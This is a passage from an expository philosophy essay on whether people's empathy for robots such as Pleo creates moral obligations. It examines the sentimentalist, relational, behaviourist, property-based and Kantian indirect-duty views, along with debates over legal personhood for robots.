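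Bryson and Kime's explanation doesn't fit well with what makes people pity robots. People pity Pleo, which neither talks nor reasons. In the conjoint experiment by Ladak and colleagues, expressing emotion counted about twice as much as using human language. Ladak and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and others in which people gave more moral consideration to robots described as able to feel, and one by Nijssen and others in which people were less willing to sacrifice beings described as having emotions. Bryson and Kime could reply that these studies measure concern, not identification, and that they were mainly explaining fears of machines taking over the world, where reasoning matters more than signs of distress. That is fair, but it leaves most of the pity for robots unexplained.

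They expect experience to correct the mistake. They think future children should be able to tell an artificial companion from a friend as easily as they can tell a painted portrait from one. The students who spent a week with the robot Cozmo provide little support for this, because their responses to its apparent pain neither fell nor rose. But a week is short, and the students presumably knew from the start that Cozmo was not a person.

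The moral part of the account also has a problem. If Bryson and Kime are right, a mother's sense of obligation to her child depends on identification too, yet nobody infers that she owes the child nothing. So they need a separate reason to show that a feeling of obligation to a robot is wrong. The reason they offer is that society is partly free to choose how it treats AI, and treating it as a tool would disrupt our existing ethics least. That is a sensible policy for machines that feel nothing. But abolishing slavery greatly disrupted slaveholding societies, so avoiding disruption can't be the only test of who counts morally.

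### From feeling obliged to being obliged

Most of roboethics can be justified without appealing to empathy for robots. For example, the reason to put a black box in a care robot is that the robot might scald somebody. Empathy could at most justify conclusions about how people should treat robots, and there are other ways to justify those. Harris and Anthis found that scholars who discuss moral consideration for artificial beings reason in various ways, such as from the effects on the beings themselves or on human society.

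Still, many people find it natural to move from pity to obligation. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Many people empathise with a robot that seems to suffer.
2. People who empathise with a being feel obliged not to hurt it.
3. So many people feel obliged not to hurt a robot that seems to suffer.
4. If people feel obliged not to hurt a being, they are obliged not to hurt it.
5. So people are obliged not to hurt a robot that seems to suffer.

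The experiments give premise 1 some support, though there are doubts about what they measured. The premise does not require the robot to have feelings. *Understanding A.I.* (Schmetkamp, 2020) compares robots with characters in films and novels, who have no feelings either. A reader can follow Anna Karenina's view of the world and grieve with her, although she does not exist. The comparison also shows that empathy may not create obligations, since readers who grieve with Anna owe her nothing.

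Premise 2 is true of many people but not everyone. Schmetkamp points out that empathy is not itself a moral attitude, because a sadist also has to grasp what his victim feels. People can empathise, feel uneasy, and still do as they are told, as the participants in Bartneck's version of the Milgram experiment did.

Premise 4 takes the argument from a fact about people's feelings to a claim about what they must do, and it is false as it stands. A woman who has left a cult may feel for years that she must obey its leader, though she has no obligation to. Many slaveholders felt no obligation to the people they enslaved, but they were obliged to free them. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained about writers who move from what "is" to what "ought" to be without explaining the step. Premise 4 states this step but doesn't explain it.

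A more careful version of the argument treats the feeling of obligation as evidence. If people feel obliged not to hurt a being, and nothing shows that the feeling is mistaken, they have some reason to think they are obliged. This version is much more plausible, and people rely on something like it whenever they trust their sense that an act is wrong before they can say why. But Pleo feels nothing, which is an obvious reason to suspect that the feeling of obligation towards it is mistaken.

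Coeckelbergh treats people's reactions to Spot as an intuition in need of support, and finds little support in two leading moral theories. Theories based on duty have traditionally concerned human beings, so they contain no rule against kicking a robot. Theories that judge acts by their consequences provide no objection either, because the robot feels no pain. His treatment of duty is rather quick, because the absence of a rule doesn't show that there shouldn't be one. His point about consequences is stronger, at least for consequences to the robot. Coeckelbergh finds this result unsatisfactory and turns to the relational view, which holds that a being's moral standing arises from how people encounter, speak of and live with it.

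Schmetkamp argues that people *should* empathise with robots. Empathy may help a nurse predict what a lifting robot will do next, but her main reason is that humans and robots increasingly share a world. By taking a robot's perspective, she argues, people can broaden their own and come to see robots as partners. She grants robots a perspective because they perceive their surroundings, evaluate them and act on the result. This is a weak sense of "perspective", since a chess program also evaluates positions but doesn't care whether it loses. She leaves the moral status of robots open, and her argument gives no reason to think that they can be wronged.

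### Hume and Smith on correcting a feeling

Hume and his friend Adam Smith held that moral judgement begins in feeling, a view now called sentimentalism. What they called "sympathy" is closer to what psychologists now call empathy. Sentimentalists can reply that premise 4 looks absurd only because it treats raw feelings as moral judgements. They would say that people first have to correct their feelings by learning the facts and allowing for their own position.

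Hume says that a diligent servant may arouse more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus, whom the master knows only from history. The master does not conclude that the servant has the better character, because he allows for the servant being near and Brutus being far away. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith describes this correction as imagining the feelings of an impartial spectator, someone who knows the situation but has no stake in it.

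The same correction applies to Darling's discomfort at seeing Pleo hang by its tail. The relevant information is that a tilt sensor triggered the squirming and whimpering, and that Pleo felt no pain. Impartiality requires her to discount Pleo's big eyes and the fact that it is hers. She then has no reason to think that something bad is happening to Pleo, though she may still feel uncomfortable, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

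Smith wrote that a man who hurts himself on a stone is angry with it for a moment, but realises on the least reflection that a thing without feeling is no proper object of revenge. He thought that gratitude also properly belongs only to beings that can feel pleasure and pain. Yet he saw nothing strange in a man who grows fond of his snuffbox and is far more upset at losing it than its price would explain. He also thought that a shipwrecked sailor would seem to act unnaturally if he burned the plank that had saved him.

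So some feelings about Pleo remain after correction. An informed and impartial onlooker can feel sorry for a child whose Pleo somebody has smashed. She can also dislike a man who enjoys making a Pleo cry, because of what his enjoyment shows about his character. Neither feeling requires her to think that anyone owes Pleo anything.

Pity doesn't always need a victim in distress. Hume observed that people pity an infant prince in the hands of his enemies all the more because he does not understand his situation. Their pity is reasonable even if the baby is content, because he has a great deal to lose, including his life. He has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for him. Suffering is the clearest way for things to go badly for a being, though perhaps not the only one. As far as anyone can tell, nothing can go better or worse for Pleo, whether its battery is full or flat.

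A sentimentalist could answer that right and wrong consist in what informed, impartial people feel. If such people kept feeling empathy for Pleo, hurting it would be wrong, whatever else was true of it. This position is consistent, but many adults would hate to cut up their old teddy bear even though they know it is only a stuffed toy. The sentimentalist must then either accept duties to teddy bears or explain which lasting feelings count as moral judgements and which are only habits.

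### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom doubts that empathy is worth correcting. In *Against Empathy* (2016) he compares it to a spotlight because it focuses concern on some people and neglects everyone else. He describes an experiment by Daniel Batson and his colleagues in which people heard about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. Those who had tried to imagine her feelings were more willing to move her up the waiting list, ahead of other children with a stronger claim. Bloom instead recommends compassion guided by reasoning, which involves caring about others' welfare without feeling what they feel.

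His objection applies especially to robots. Pleo is small, close at hand and has the eyes of a baby animal, so it attracts empathy easily. Meanwhile, people kill an estimated one trillion fish a year, according to Darling, and campaigners have had little success getting the public to care how the fish die.

In her essay, Darling grants that empathy is selective and sometimes misguided, but she would let it guide people as long as they apply it with awareness and ask what they can learn from it. Someone who notices that she likes a robot dinosaur better than a live slug may learn from that bias and start to wonder about how she treats slugs. Coeckelbergh's doubts about deciding moral standing from a being's properties suggest that reasoning without empathy has a poor record too. People have often been confident that slaves or animals lacked the required properties.

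Darling goes further and says that less empathic people don't care much about anyone, while empathic people are more likely to be kind to robots, animals and humans alike. Her evidence for this is weaker. Her experiment with hexbugs linked empathic concern to hesitation before hitting a toy, but it did not test how the same people treated animals or other humans. She also cites a 2019 study by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino, which found that Americans who wanted the government to help with health care were over 80 percent more likely to support animal rights than those who didn't. This finding connects two political opinions, and she cites no measure of empathy from the study.

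Her reply succeeds in defending empathy as a way of noticing possible distress, since a whimper is a good reason to go and look. But it does not show that empathy is a good measure of how much a being matters, and Bloom seems to be right that it isn't. They disagree less than his title suggests, because the compassion he favours is also a feeling that reasoning corrects, which is roughly what Hume and Smith wanted.

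### A puppy, a Pleo, a goldfish and a food mixer

Suppose a house is filling with smoke and a neighbour has time to carry out two of these four things: a puppy, a Pleo that is crying out, a goldfish in a bowl and a food mixer. Assume that the goldfish can feel pain and the Pleo can't.

| | Has interests | Has no interests |
|---|---|---|
| **Arouses empathy** | Puppy | Pleo |
| **Arouses little or no empathy** | Goldfish | Food mixer |

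Empathy would lead the neighbour to save the puppy and Pleo, but of the four, only the puppy and the goldfish have something to lose. Her empathy is a good guide to the puppy and the mixer, but it misleads her about Pleo and the goldfish. She may still have a good reason to save Pleo, for instance that a little girl in the house would be heartbroken without it, but then she would be saving it for the girl's sake.

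Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, name both kinds of error for artificial beings. A system "overshoots" if it arouses stronger emotions than its capacities and moral status warrant, as Pleo does, and "undershoots" if it arouses weaker ones. Overshooting may only waste some kindness, but in the burning house it also leads to the goldfish's death, because the neighbour can't carry everything. Undershooting leaves a being that matters without help.

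Empathy leads to the right answer in two of the four cases, but its reliability also depends on how common each case is. There are vastly more fish than robot dinosaurs, so at present a lack of empathy for animals probably does much more harm than empathy wasted on machines.

Empathy is a less reliable guide to suffering in robots than in animals, though, because how much of it a robot arouses depends largely on what its makers chose to build. A puppy's yelp is decent evidence of pain because the two evolved together, whereas Pleo whimpers because an engineer connected the sound to a tilt sensor. The same engineer could have left the sound out or put it in a food mixer. The problem would remain even if some future robot really could suffer. People would be right to pity such a robot if it had a soft voice and large eyes, but partly by luck, since hardly anyone would pity it if the company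 had built it as a grey box for inspecting sewers.

To tell these cases apart, people need a way to find out whether a robot has interests without relying on how it makes them feel, which may be very hard. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that Schwitzgebel's proposal, that AI systems should arouse emotions that fit their moral standing, presupposes that somebody can assess that standing with reasonable confidence. The neighbour in the burning house has the same difficulty if she isn't sure whether the goldfish has interests, and listening more closely to Pleo won't resolve it.

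## Can a robot be owed anything for its own sake?

When Rosa's grandson kicks her humanoid robot down the stairs, he owes his grandmother an apology and probably some money. Whether he also owes the robot anything depends on whether it has moral standing. Most philosophers try to settle this by asking what the robot itself is like, above all whether it can feel. Others think moral standing comes from how people live with a robot and speak about it. On either view, he owes the robot nothing if the kick is wrong only because it makes him callous, since the duty would have to be to the robot itself.

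### Looking for the right property

On the properties view, a being has moral standing because of what it is like in itself. Coeckelbergh, who rejects this view, sets out its reasoning roughly as follows:

1. All beings with property P have moral standing.
2. This robot has property P.
3. So this robot has moral standing.

People more often use the argument to deny that robots have moral standing. They reason that all conscious beings have moral standing and Rosa's robot isn't conscious, so it has none. This doesn't follow, just as "all dogs are animals, and a cat isn't a dog" doesn't show that a cat isn't an animal. The conclusion would follow if premise 1 were that *only* conscious beings have moral standing, but that is a stronger claim and needs its own defence.

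The most popular candidate for P is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Sentience is an appealing candidate because a being that can suffer, unlike a stone, has something at stake in how others treat it. *Social Robots and Society*, a 2023 survey by the philosopher Sven Nyholm and colleagues, reports that most authors doubt that any current robot is sentient, though some think people could build one that is.

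David Gunkel, in *The Rights of Machines*, objects that suffering is a poor test of whether a robot is owed anything. Engineers have already built machines that act as if they were in pain, such as Simroid, a robot for training dentists that cries out when a student hurts it. Nobody can directly observe another being's pain, whether that being is a person or an animal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that nobody can build a computer that feels pain, because people haven't decided what pain is.

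Suffering may still be the right thing to test for, even though these points show that the test is hard to apply. Some cases are also easier than others. Nobody can feel a stray dog's pain, but the dog has nerves and a brain much like a person's, while Simroid's cry needs only a sensor and a loudspeaker. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whom Gunkel cites, raise a more troubling point. If the only way to prove that a robot can suffer is to build one that does, then proving it might wrong the robot.

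Consciousness, or having any experience at all, is a broader candidate. A machine that saw colours but felt neither pleasure nor pain would be conscious but not sentient, as philosophers usually use the words. It isn't obvious that such a machine could be better or worse off, so anyone who picks consciousness has to explain why seeing blue is enough for the machine to be owed something. Gunkel adds that researchers disagree about what "consciousness" means and may be using the word for several different things.

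The criteria for moral agency that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 are much easier to check. They are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside prompt, and adaptable if experience can change the rules it follows. Whether a robot meets the criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features the observer is looking at. Someone watching Rosa's robot in the kitchen sees it learn where the cups go, while an engineer reading its code might see only fixed instructions for adjusting numbers.

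Coeckelbergh considers using the same criteria for moral patients. Rosa's robot would then already have moral standing, but so would a thermostat that learns when the family gets up, and nobody thinks switching it off for the summer wrongs it. He rejects the idea for a similar reason. Most people think a robot could meet all these criteria and still feel nothing when someone abuses it.

It is also unclear whether Floridi would count robots as moral patients. Veruggio and Operto report that he counts anything people can act upon for good or evil as a moral patient, whereas Nyholm reports that Floridi thinks robots can be moral agents but not moral patients.

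### Is behaving like an animal enough?

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a human-looking face made by Hanson Robotics. Sarah Porter, who founded a conference on AI, joked in response that she was putting her phone in a dress, naming it Isobel and giving it walking lessons. Her joke reflects the common view that no amount of acting can give a machine moral standing if it has no mental life.

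John Danaher disagrees in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*. He defends "ethical behaviourism", the view that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that people widely agree has moral standing, it is right to give the robot the same standing. For example, if people owe it to a mouse not to hurt it without good reason, they owe the same to a robot that behaves like a mouse across the relevant situations. The match only has to be rough, since no two people behave exactly alike. Porter's phone would not qualify, because a dress and a walk are a very small part of what people do.

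Danaher does not deny that sentience ultimately gives a being moral standing. But nobody has direct access to another's experience, so people have to infer it from behaviour. He thinks it would be unfair to accept behaviour as evidence of sentience in a mouse but not in a machine.

He applies this even to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that looks and acts exactly like a human but has no experiences. People should treat it as they treat anyone else, because they could never have a reason to think it was different. When a reviewer asked what should happen if somebody had confirmed that it was a zombie, he answered that nobody could confirm this, because no evidence could outweigh its behaviour.

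The zombie is a convenient example for Danaher because by definition it shows no sign of lacking consciousness, whereas real robots show many. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that people conclude that a dog feels pain because pain best explains why it screams when somebody hits it, shrinks away and avoids that person afterwards. They don't reach that conclusion by checking whether the dog behaves like something else.

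To show the difference, he imagines a robot that finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit and wags its tail like a dog. No animal behaves like this, so comparing it with animals would give it no moral standing, even if it had the same processor as a robot dog that passed the test. Asking for the best explanation avoids this odd result, because pain could explain the roar as well as it explains a yelp.

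But people looking for the best explanation need to consider all the relevant evidence, and Smids includes how the robot was designed, what its designers intended and what it is made of. Pleo's tilt sensor and sound file completely explain its whimper, so adding pain would be like adding grief to explain why a music box plays a sad tune. Smids also points out that someone who infers a hidden property from behaviour has to say which property it is. So ethical behaviourism can't avoid the argument over sentience and consciousness, though Danaher hoped it would.

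Danaher could reply that his definition of behaviour includes brain activity, because scientists can observe it, so it could also include what happens in a robot's circuits. Pleo would then fail his test, because very little happens in it when somebody holds it up by the tail, compared with what happens in a puppy. This would bring Danaher much closer to Smids, but he would have to give up his claim that what goes on "on the inside" doesn't matter. And a designer's intentions are not part of a robot's behaviour on any definition.

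Smids seems clearly right about simple robots. His evidence is less decisive for a robot that has learned its behaviour from examples, because its designers may not be able to explain why it cries out. They would still know what they had trained it on, though, and if the examples were thousands of recordings of people crying, that would largely explain the sound.

### The relational view

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think it is a mistake to start by looking for a property that gives a being moral status, and they look instead at people's relations with it. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* groups this relational view with Danaher's ethical behaviourism as the most promising forms of what it calls minimalism. Neither view requires proof that a robot has a mind. But ethical behaviourism still requires the robot to behave in the right way, whereas the relational view focuses mainly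 on people.

Coeckelbergh begins by doubting both premises of the properties argument. He says we can't be certain that all beings of a certain type have a certain standing, because people have so often been wrong about slaves and animals. He says we also can't be certain that a particular being has the relevant property, because scientists keep discovering new facts about fish and plants, and no human knows what it is like to experience the world as a fish.

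These are good reasons to be less confident, but not to stop looking for morally relevant properties. If a scientist discovers that fish feel pain, people who hear about it have a reason to treat fish better, because feeling pain matters. Similarly, slaveholders were wrong partly because they denied or ignored what enslaved people could think and feel.

Coeckelbergh's deeper complaint is that the procedure, which he compares to dissection, puts beings at a distance. The philosopher reduces a being to the features that are supposed to matter and inspects them from what Thomas Nagel called a "view from nowhere", losing sight of the being as somebody meets it. Rosa knows her robot as the thing that brings her glasses every morning and asks how she slept, not as a list of sensors. The complaint is fair in this respect, since a philosopher who has never seen Rosa with her robot may misunderstand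 what she would lose if it broke.

But distance can also be useful. A judge doesn't try her own brother, because closeness can make people unfair as well as perceptive. Rosa knows far more than a stranger about what the robot means to her, but she is no better able to tell whether it feels anything, and the company that built it designed it to give her the impression that it does.

In place of the properties argument, Coeckelbergh proposes that moral standing results from relations rather than being discovered beforehand, and that language does much to shape it. One person may call a robot "it" and "the appliance", while another calls it "he" and "my companion", and each way of talking makes certain treatment of the robot seem natural. He compares this to John Searle's account of money, in which a piece of paper is a banknote because people collectively count it as one.

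Rosa can't give her robot standing just by calling it a friend. Coeckelbergh draws here on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that words get their meaning from their use in a shared way of life. People in Rosa's town already speak of robots as things, and such habits change slowly. Coeckelbergh thinks this explains why people find their own pity for robots so confusing. In *La Cour des Miracles*, an installation by Bill Vorn and Louis-Philippe Demers, metal structures move and groan as though in pain. Visitors may feel for them, but they have no accepted way to talk about a machine as more than a thing.

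Gunkel reaches a similar position through the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Levinas held that another being confronts us and demands a response before we know what it is, which reverses the usual assumption that we should find out what something is before deciding how to treat it. Gunkel says experiments confirm this. In one, Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues asked participants to switch off a robot and wipe its memory, and the participants hesitated when it begged them not to.

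The experiment suggests that people respond to a robot before they have worked out what it is, or even when they already know. But how long they hesitated can't show whether the robot had any claim on them. Coeckelbergh is more careful when he uses Darling's hexbug experiment. He makes only the descriptive claim that a robot's standing depends on how people talk about it. Even this is a strong reading of the data, since the effect of the stories was barely significant. It would also be simpler to say that people's *treatment* of the bug depended on what they had read.

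The relational view leads to quite modest advice. Coeckelbergh recommends caution and patience, and suggests responding to apparent suffering "just in case the suffering is real". The advice is sensible, but if it matters whether the suffering is real, then it also matters what the robot is like in itself, which is the question he wanted to get away from.

### Would standing depend on popularity?

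If people's relations with a robot give it moral standing, HitchBOT, which had admirers in several countries, would seem to have had more standing than a sewer-inspection robot that had none, only because people liked it. The same worry arises for human beings. A hermit whom everybody has forgotten has few relations with anyone, but it would still be wrong to kill him.

Slavery makes the problem clearer. In a slaveholding society, both the law and everyday speech treated enslaved people as property. If standing is an outcome of relations and language, it seems to follow that enslaved people had no standing until other people changed their minds. Coeckelbergh plainly doesn't believe this, since he calls the exclusion of slaves a mistake. But it could only be a mistake if there was already some fact about their standing that slaveholders got wrong.

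Gunkel expects critics to accuse him of relativism, and he accepts the label. He uses Robert Scott's definition, on which relativism means that "standards have to be established cooperatively and renewed repeatedly", not that there are no standards. He thinks this makes people more responsible, because they can't appeal to a fixed list of criteria and have to answer for whom they leave out. Coeckelbergh similarly says that his approach helps people criticise the language they use to exclude others.

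The reply is partly right. Abolitionists did have to change how people spoke and felt, and a list of properties alone would not have done that. But the reply leaves open who gets to cooperate in establishing the standards. Slaveholders cooperated effectively with each other, and anyone who objects that they should have consulted the people they enslaved is assuming that those people already counted before any agreement included them.

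A more limited relational view could avoid this difficulty. On this view, relations create extra duties only to beings that already have standing, as a father has duties to his daughter that he doesn't have to other children. Hardly anyone would object to that, but it wouldn't establish any duties to Rosa's robot unless the robot already had standing.

### Two arguments from empathy

The relational view can include empathy but does not depend on it. Two researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark make empathy central to their case.

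Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, distinguishes several ways of grasping that a man in tears is sad. An onlooker may work it out from the tears, or may come to feel sad too. More often she simply sees that he is sad, without any reasoning. Quick takes this last, basic kind of empathy from the phenomenologists Edith Stein and Max Scheler, who studied how things appear in experience. It presents the man to her as someone who is having experiences. Quick then argues as follows:

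1. The feelings a person has for a robot are as genuine as her feelings for a human, whatever goes on inside the robot.
2. Perceiving something as an experiencing being is the same kind of experience whatever that thing really is.
3. When people perceive an action as intentional, they perceive it as coming from an experiencing being.
4. People owe moral consideration to whatever they perceive as an experiencing being.

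It follows that someone who sees Pleo as hurt owes it at least minimal consideration, even if she knows that it feels nothing. Quick thinks that if she also sympathises with it, she grants it a higher standing, because sympathy involves judging that its trouble is serious, that it isn't to blame and that it matters to her. Quick acknowledges that this conclusion resembles those of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, but a single perception is enough to reach it, without a shared language or long acquaintance.

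Premise 1, that the feelings are genuine, is hard to deny. Stein observed that a woman's love for a man is real even if he turns out not to be the person she took him for. Premise 2 is also plausible. The problem arises from combining premises 3 and 4. Nyholm notes that people see social meaning even in the movements of geometric figures. When a triangle in a cartoon seems to chase a circle, viewers see the chase as intentional, so by Quick's argument they would owe the circle some moral consideration.

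Quick defends premise 4 with Scheler's account of brutality, which means perceiving another's experience and disregarding it. A man who hears his victim scream and carries on is brutal. Someone who treats another person as "a mere log of wood" dehumanises that person, but isn't brutal in this sense because he never perceived any experience to disregard. Quick regards both as failures to take in what experience presents, and argues that refusing consideration to a robot that one perceives as suffering is the same sort of failure.

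The man who sees a log fails to recognize that a person who can suffer is there. He isn't ignoring any part of his own experience, because he sees only a log. This explanation of his failure depends on what the victim is like, so it doesn't support the claim that a robot that can't suffer is owed anything for its own sake.

Quick also says that someone who genuinely experiences a robot as a mere object commits no moral failure by disregarding it. This has a strange result: if Rosa's grandson sees only an appliance, he does not wrong the robot by kicking it on the stairs, but Rosa, who sees a companion, would wrong it by doing the same. It is hard to believe that the boy owed the robot anything if he could escape the obligation by being insensitive.

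Simon Balle (2021), in *Empathic responses and moral status for social robots*, starts from the ideas of the Danish theologian K. E. Løgstrup (1905–1981). Løgstrup agreed with Martin Luther that people are "curved in" on themselves, absorbed in their own concerns. But he thought people can also respond to someone else's need with trust or mercy before they have had time to think. He called such responses "sovereign expressions of life" and valued them because they are unplanned. He believed that someone who has to remind herself of her duty to be kind has already failed to love.

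Balle concludes that people may treat robots as moral patients because doing so can be good for the people. The example is a friend of Balle's who met two lost tourists looking for a meal after everything in her small town had closed. She took them home and cooked for them before asking herself what her family would say. It became one of her best memories and left her feeling more open to the world. If the tourists had been actors who weren't hungry, or very sophisticated robots, she would have helped nobody, but she might still have escaped her self-absorption.

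Balle notices a problem that also affects the relational view. If standing depends on people's responses, a robot would be a moral patient for one user and not for another, and would stop being one when a user lost interest. He therefore claims only that treating a robot as a moral patient is permissible, not obligatory, and that this permission applies to one person and one robot at a time.

This avoids the contradiction, but it gives up any claim that someone owes the robot something. Rosa may treat her robot as a moral patient, just as she may talk to her plants, but nobody wrongs the robot by declining to. Balle is also clear that the benefit goes to the human. His argument therefore defends people who feel for robots against the charge of foolishness, and it has some merit as such a defence. Even so, it may go further than Løgstrup wanted, since Balle himself suspects that someone who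 followed Løgstrup closely could say that a sovereign expression needs another being who really benefits.

Balle's argument also can't be anyone's motive for being kind, though it can justify the kindness afterwards. A man who comforted a robot to become less self-absorbed would still be thinking about himself, which is what Løgstrup wanted people to escape.

Balle also raises the objection that companies could exploit his argument by building robots that bait people into empathy. He replies that people already do this to each other, and that a response can be good even if somebody provoked it for bad reasons. That is true of the tourist who exaggerates his hunger. But a company can sell robots that exaggerate in the same way to a million households, and Balle accepts that robots make the problem bigger. He would want designers to discourage empathy where it harmed people's relationships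 with one another.

### Bryson's case for robots as property

In her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Joanna Bryson argues that robots should be "built, marketed and considered legally as slaves, not companion peers" (quoted in Gunkel). By "slaves" she means property, and she argues that people have no moral obligations to such property. According to Nyholm, Vincent Müller argues more gently that someone who mistreats a robot can wrong an owner who is attached to it, but cannot wrong the robot itself, just as no one can wrong a pencil or a toaster.

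Coeckelbergh notes that Bryson leaves open the possibility that a machine could one day have moral standing. But she argues that because people design robots, they can decide whether there will ever be one to which they owe something, and that they should decide against it. On this view, people should not build a robot that might suffer.

The word "slaves" has hurt her argument. Gunkel warns that her approach deliberately creates a new class of servants and could have devastating consequences "for us and others". He also quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is less worried. Brooks says that nobody feels bad about a refrigerator working day and night, and that most robots will be no different. But he expects trouble with the robots that people make intelligent, give emotions to and empathise with.

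Bryson answers the comparison with slavery by arguing that slavery was monstrous because the slaves were people, whereas owning a machine that feels nothing has no victim. This seems right about Rosa's laundry-folder, though Bryson's point would have been easier to see if she had chosen a word other than "slave".

Bryson's position is weaker if a company ignores her advice and builds a robot that can suffer, perhaps without meaning to. The company was wrong to build it, but it would be unjust to treat the robot as an appliance because it should never have been made. A rule that robots are always property gives the wrong answer here, where the answer matters most to the robot. Bryson could accept an exception for such robots, but people would then need a way to recognise them, which would bring back the argument about sentience. Nyholm thinks her policy would restrict research too much. He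 prefers a middle course, in which robots come with warnings about what they can and can't do, so that people know how to treat them.

### Are robot rights a distraction?

In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk object to the whole debate about robot rights. They think robots are artefacts through which people act on the world and on each other, and so cannot have rights. They reject both granting robots rights and calling them slaves, because both proposals treat robots as candidates for rights. They argue that while academics discuss the matter, biased software, exploitative work and the loss of privacy are harming the people least able to resist.

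In Rosa's house, for example, one could ask how much the company pays the employee who steers her robot from a distant office, and how long the shifts are. Pay and hours affect people now, and discussing whether the robot minds falling downstairs won't answer these questions. Talk of the robot's feelings might even benefit the company by making the employee easier to forget.

This is persuasive as an argument about priorities, at least while nobody has good evidence that a robot can suffer. It resembles Veruggio's reason for putting robots' own claims aside in 2006. But a less urgent question can still have an answer, and most researchers can care about more than one thing. People who campaign for animals have often been told that they should help humans instead, but it doesn't follow that animals have no claims.

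The argument that robots are the wrong kind of thing to be owed anything is less convincing. It describes today's robots well, but if a future machine could feel pain, its pain would be no less bad because people had made it and were using it to act on each other. Birhane and van Dijk would probably reply that such a machine is a fantasy, but that claim about what engineers can build would need evidence about machines and minds.

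Nyholm instead thinks the debate itself shows how much social robots unsettle ordinary ideas about persons and things, since people don't argue about the moral standing of most technologies. This explains the interest in the subject, but not why it deserves more of people's time than the employee in the distant office.

### Robots as legal persons

A legal person is anything that can have legal rights and duties, which means it can, for example, own property and be sued. Companies are legal persons, though nobody thinks a company feels pain. Lawmakers could therefore make a robot a legal person for purely practical reasons, without believing that anyone can wrong it.

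In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider, in the long run, a special legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They would be "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The aim was practical, to ensure that victims got compensation when it was hard to say whose fault an accident was. If Rosa's robot scalded her, she might have a claim against the robot itself, which would presumably need a fund or an insurance policy to pay her.

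In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics wrote an open letter urging the European Commission to reject legal personality for robots. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and they objected to each legal model it might follow. They argued that a robot with the status of a human being could claim human rights such as dignity or pay, while a robot with the status of a company would still need people to represent and direct it. The Commission did not propose the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

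By contrast, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to the robot Sophia, but Danaher reports that many people thought it was a marketing stunt. Bryson called it insulting, given that the Saudi government did not recognise the full rights of many human beings, particularly women and migrant workers.

Some American states have since ruled out legal personhood for machines. A 2022 Idaho law does so, and also excludes animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids public bodies to recognise AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather as legal persons. Neither law settles whether anyone can wrong a robot, since Idaho also denies legal personhood to dogs but still makes it a crime to torture them.

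## Is cruelty to a robot wrong if the robot feels nothing?

Suppose Rosa's grandson now visits every Sunday and kicks her robot in the shins until it says "Please stop, that hurts". The kicks do no damage. An engineer at the company that built the robot kicks another of the same model dozens of times a day to test its balance. Most people would want to scold the boy but not the engineer, even if they were certain that neither robot felt anything.

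If nobody can wrong the robot, what the boy did must be wrong for some other reason. Many philosophers say he breached an indirect duty, which governs how he treats the robot but is owed to other people or to himself rather than to the robot.

### Kant's dog

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, used this idea to explain why people should be kind to animals. He thought that only beings who can govern themselves by reason have moral standing, which excluded animals even though he accepted that they feel pain. In his *Lectures on Ethics* he imagines a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer work for him. According to Kant, the man breaks no duty to the dog, but he damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself" that he ought to exercise because of his duties to humanity.

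Kant's argument against cruelty to animals is partly a prediction that people who are cruel to them also become hard in their dealings with humans. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he adds that such cruelty violates a person's duty to himself, because it dulls his feeling for animals' suffering and so weakens a disposition that helps him treat people well. On this version, someone who is cruel to an animal has failed in a duty even if he never hurts a human.

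### Darling's extension to robots

In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) asks whether people's tendency to project emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, similar to animal abuse laws. She argues that treating animals inhumanely makes people inhumane and that the same logic applies to social robots, an argument that doesn't depend on the robots suffering.

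The philosopher Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the reasoning like this:

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly. (This is the empirical premise.)
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

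A "sentient-like" robot looks and behaves like a being that can feel, so a welding arm doesn't count. Treating it badly means treating it in ways that would be wrong if it had moral standing. Premise 2 is easy to accept as long as other reasons can outweigh it. Premise 1 is a causal claim that psychologists could in principle find to be false.

Property law already lets Rosa complain if a stranger smashes her robot, but it doesn't stop a man from beating his own robot in his garage. Flattery points out that a law based on this argument would stop him, just as animal cruelty laws protect a dog from its owner. Such a law would presumably need an exemption for the engineer.

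He also considers the objection that the same reasoning would ban too much. Drinking and stressful jobs such as policing may also make people more likely to treat others badly, and hardly anyone wants to outlaw them. He answers that only very lifelike robots would need protection, and that deciding how much morality to put into law is hard for everybody. This is true, but it means that proving premise 1 would not be enough to justify Darling's law. Lawmakers would also have to know that the effect was large enough to be worth a ban.

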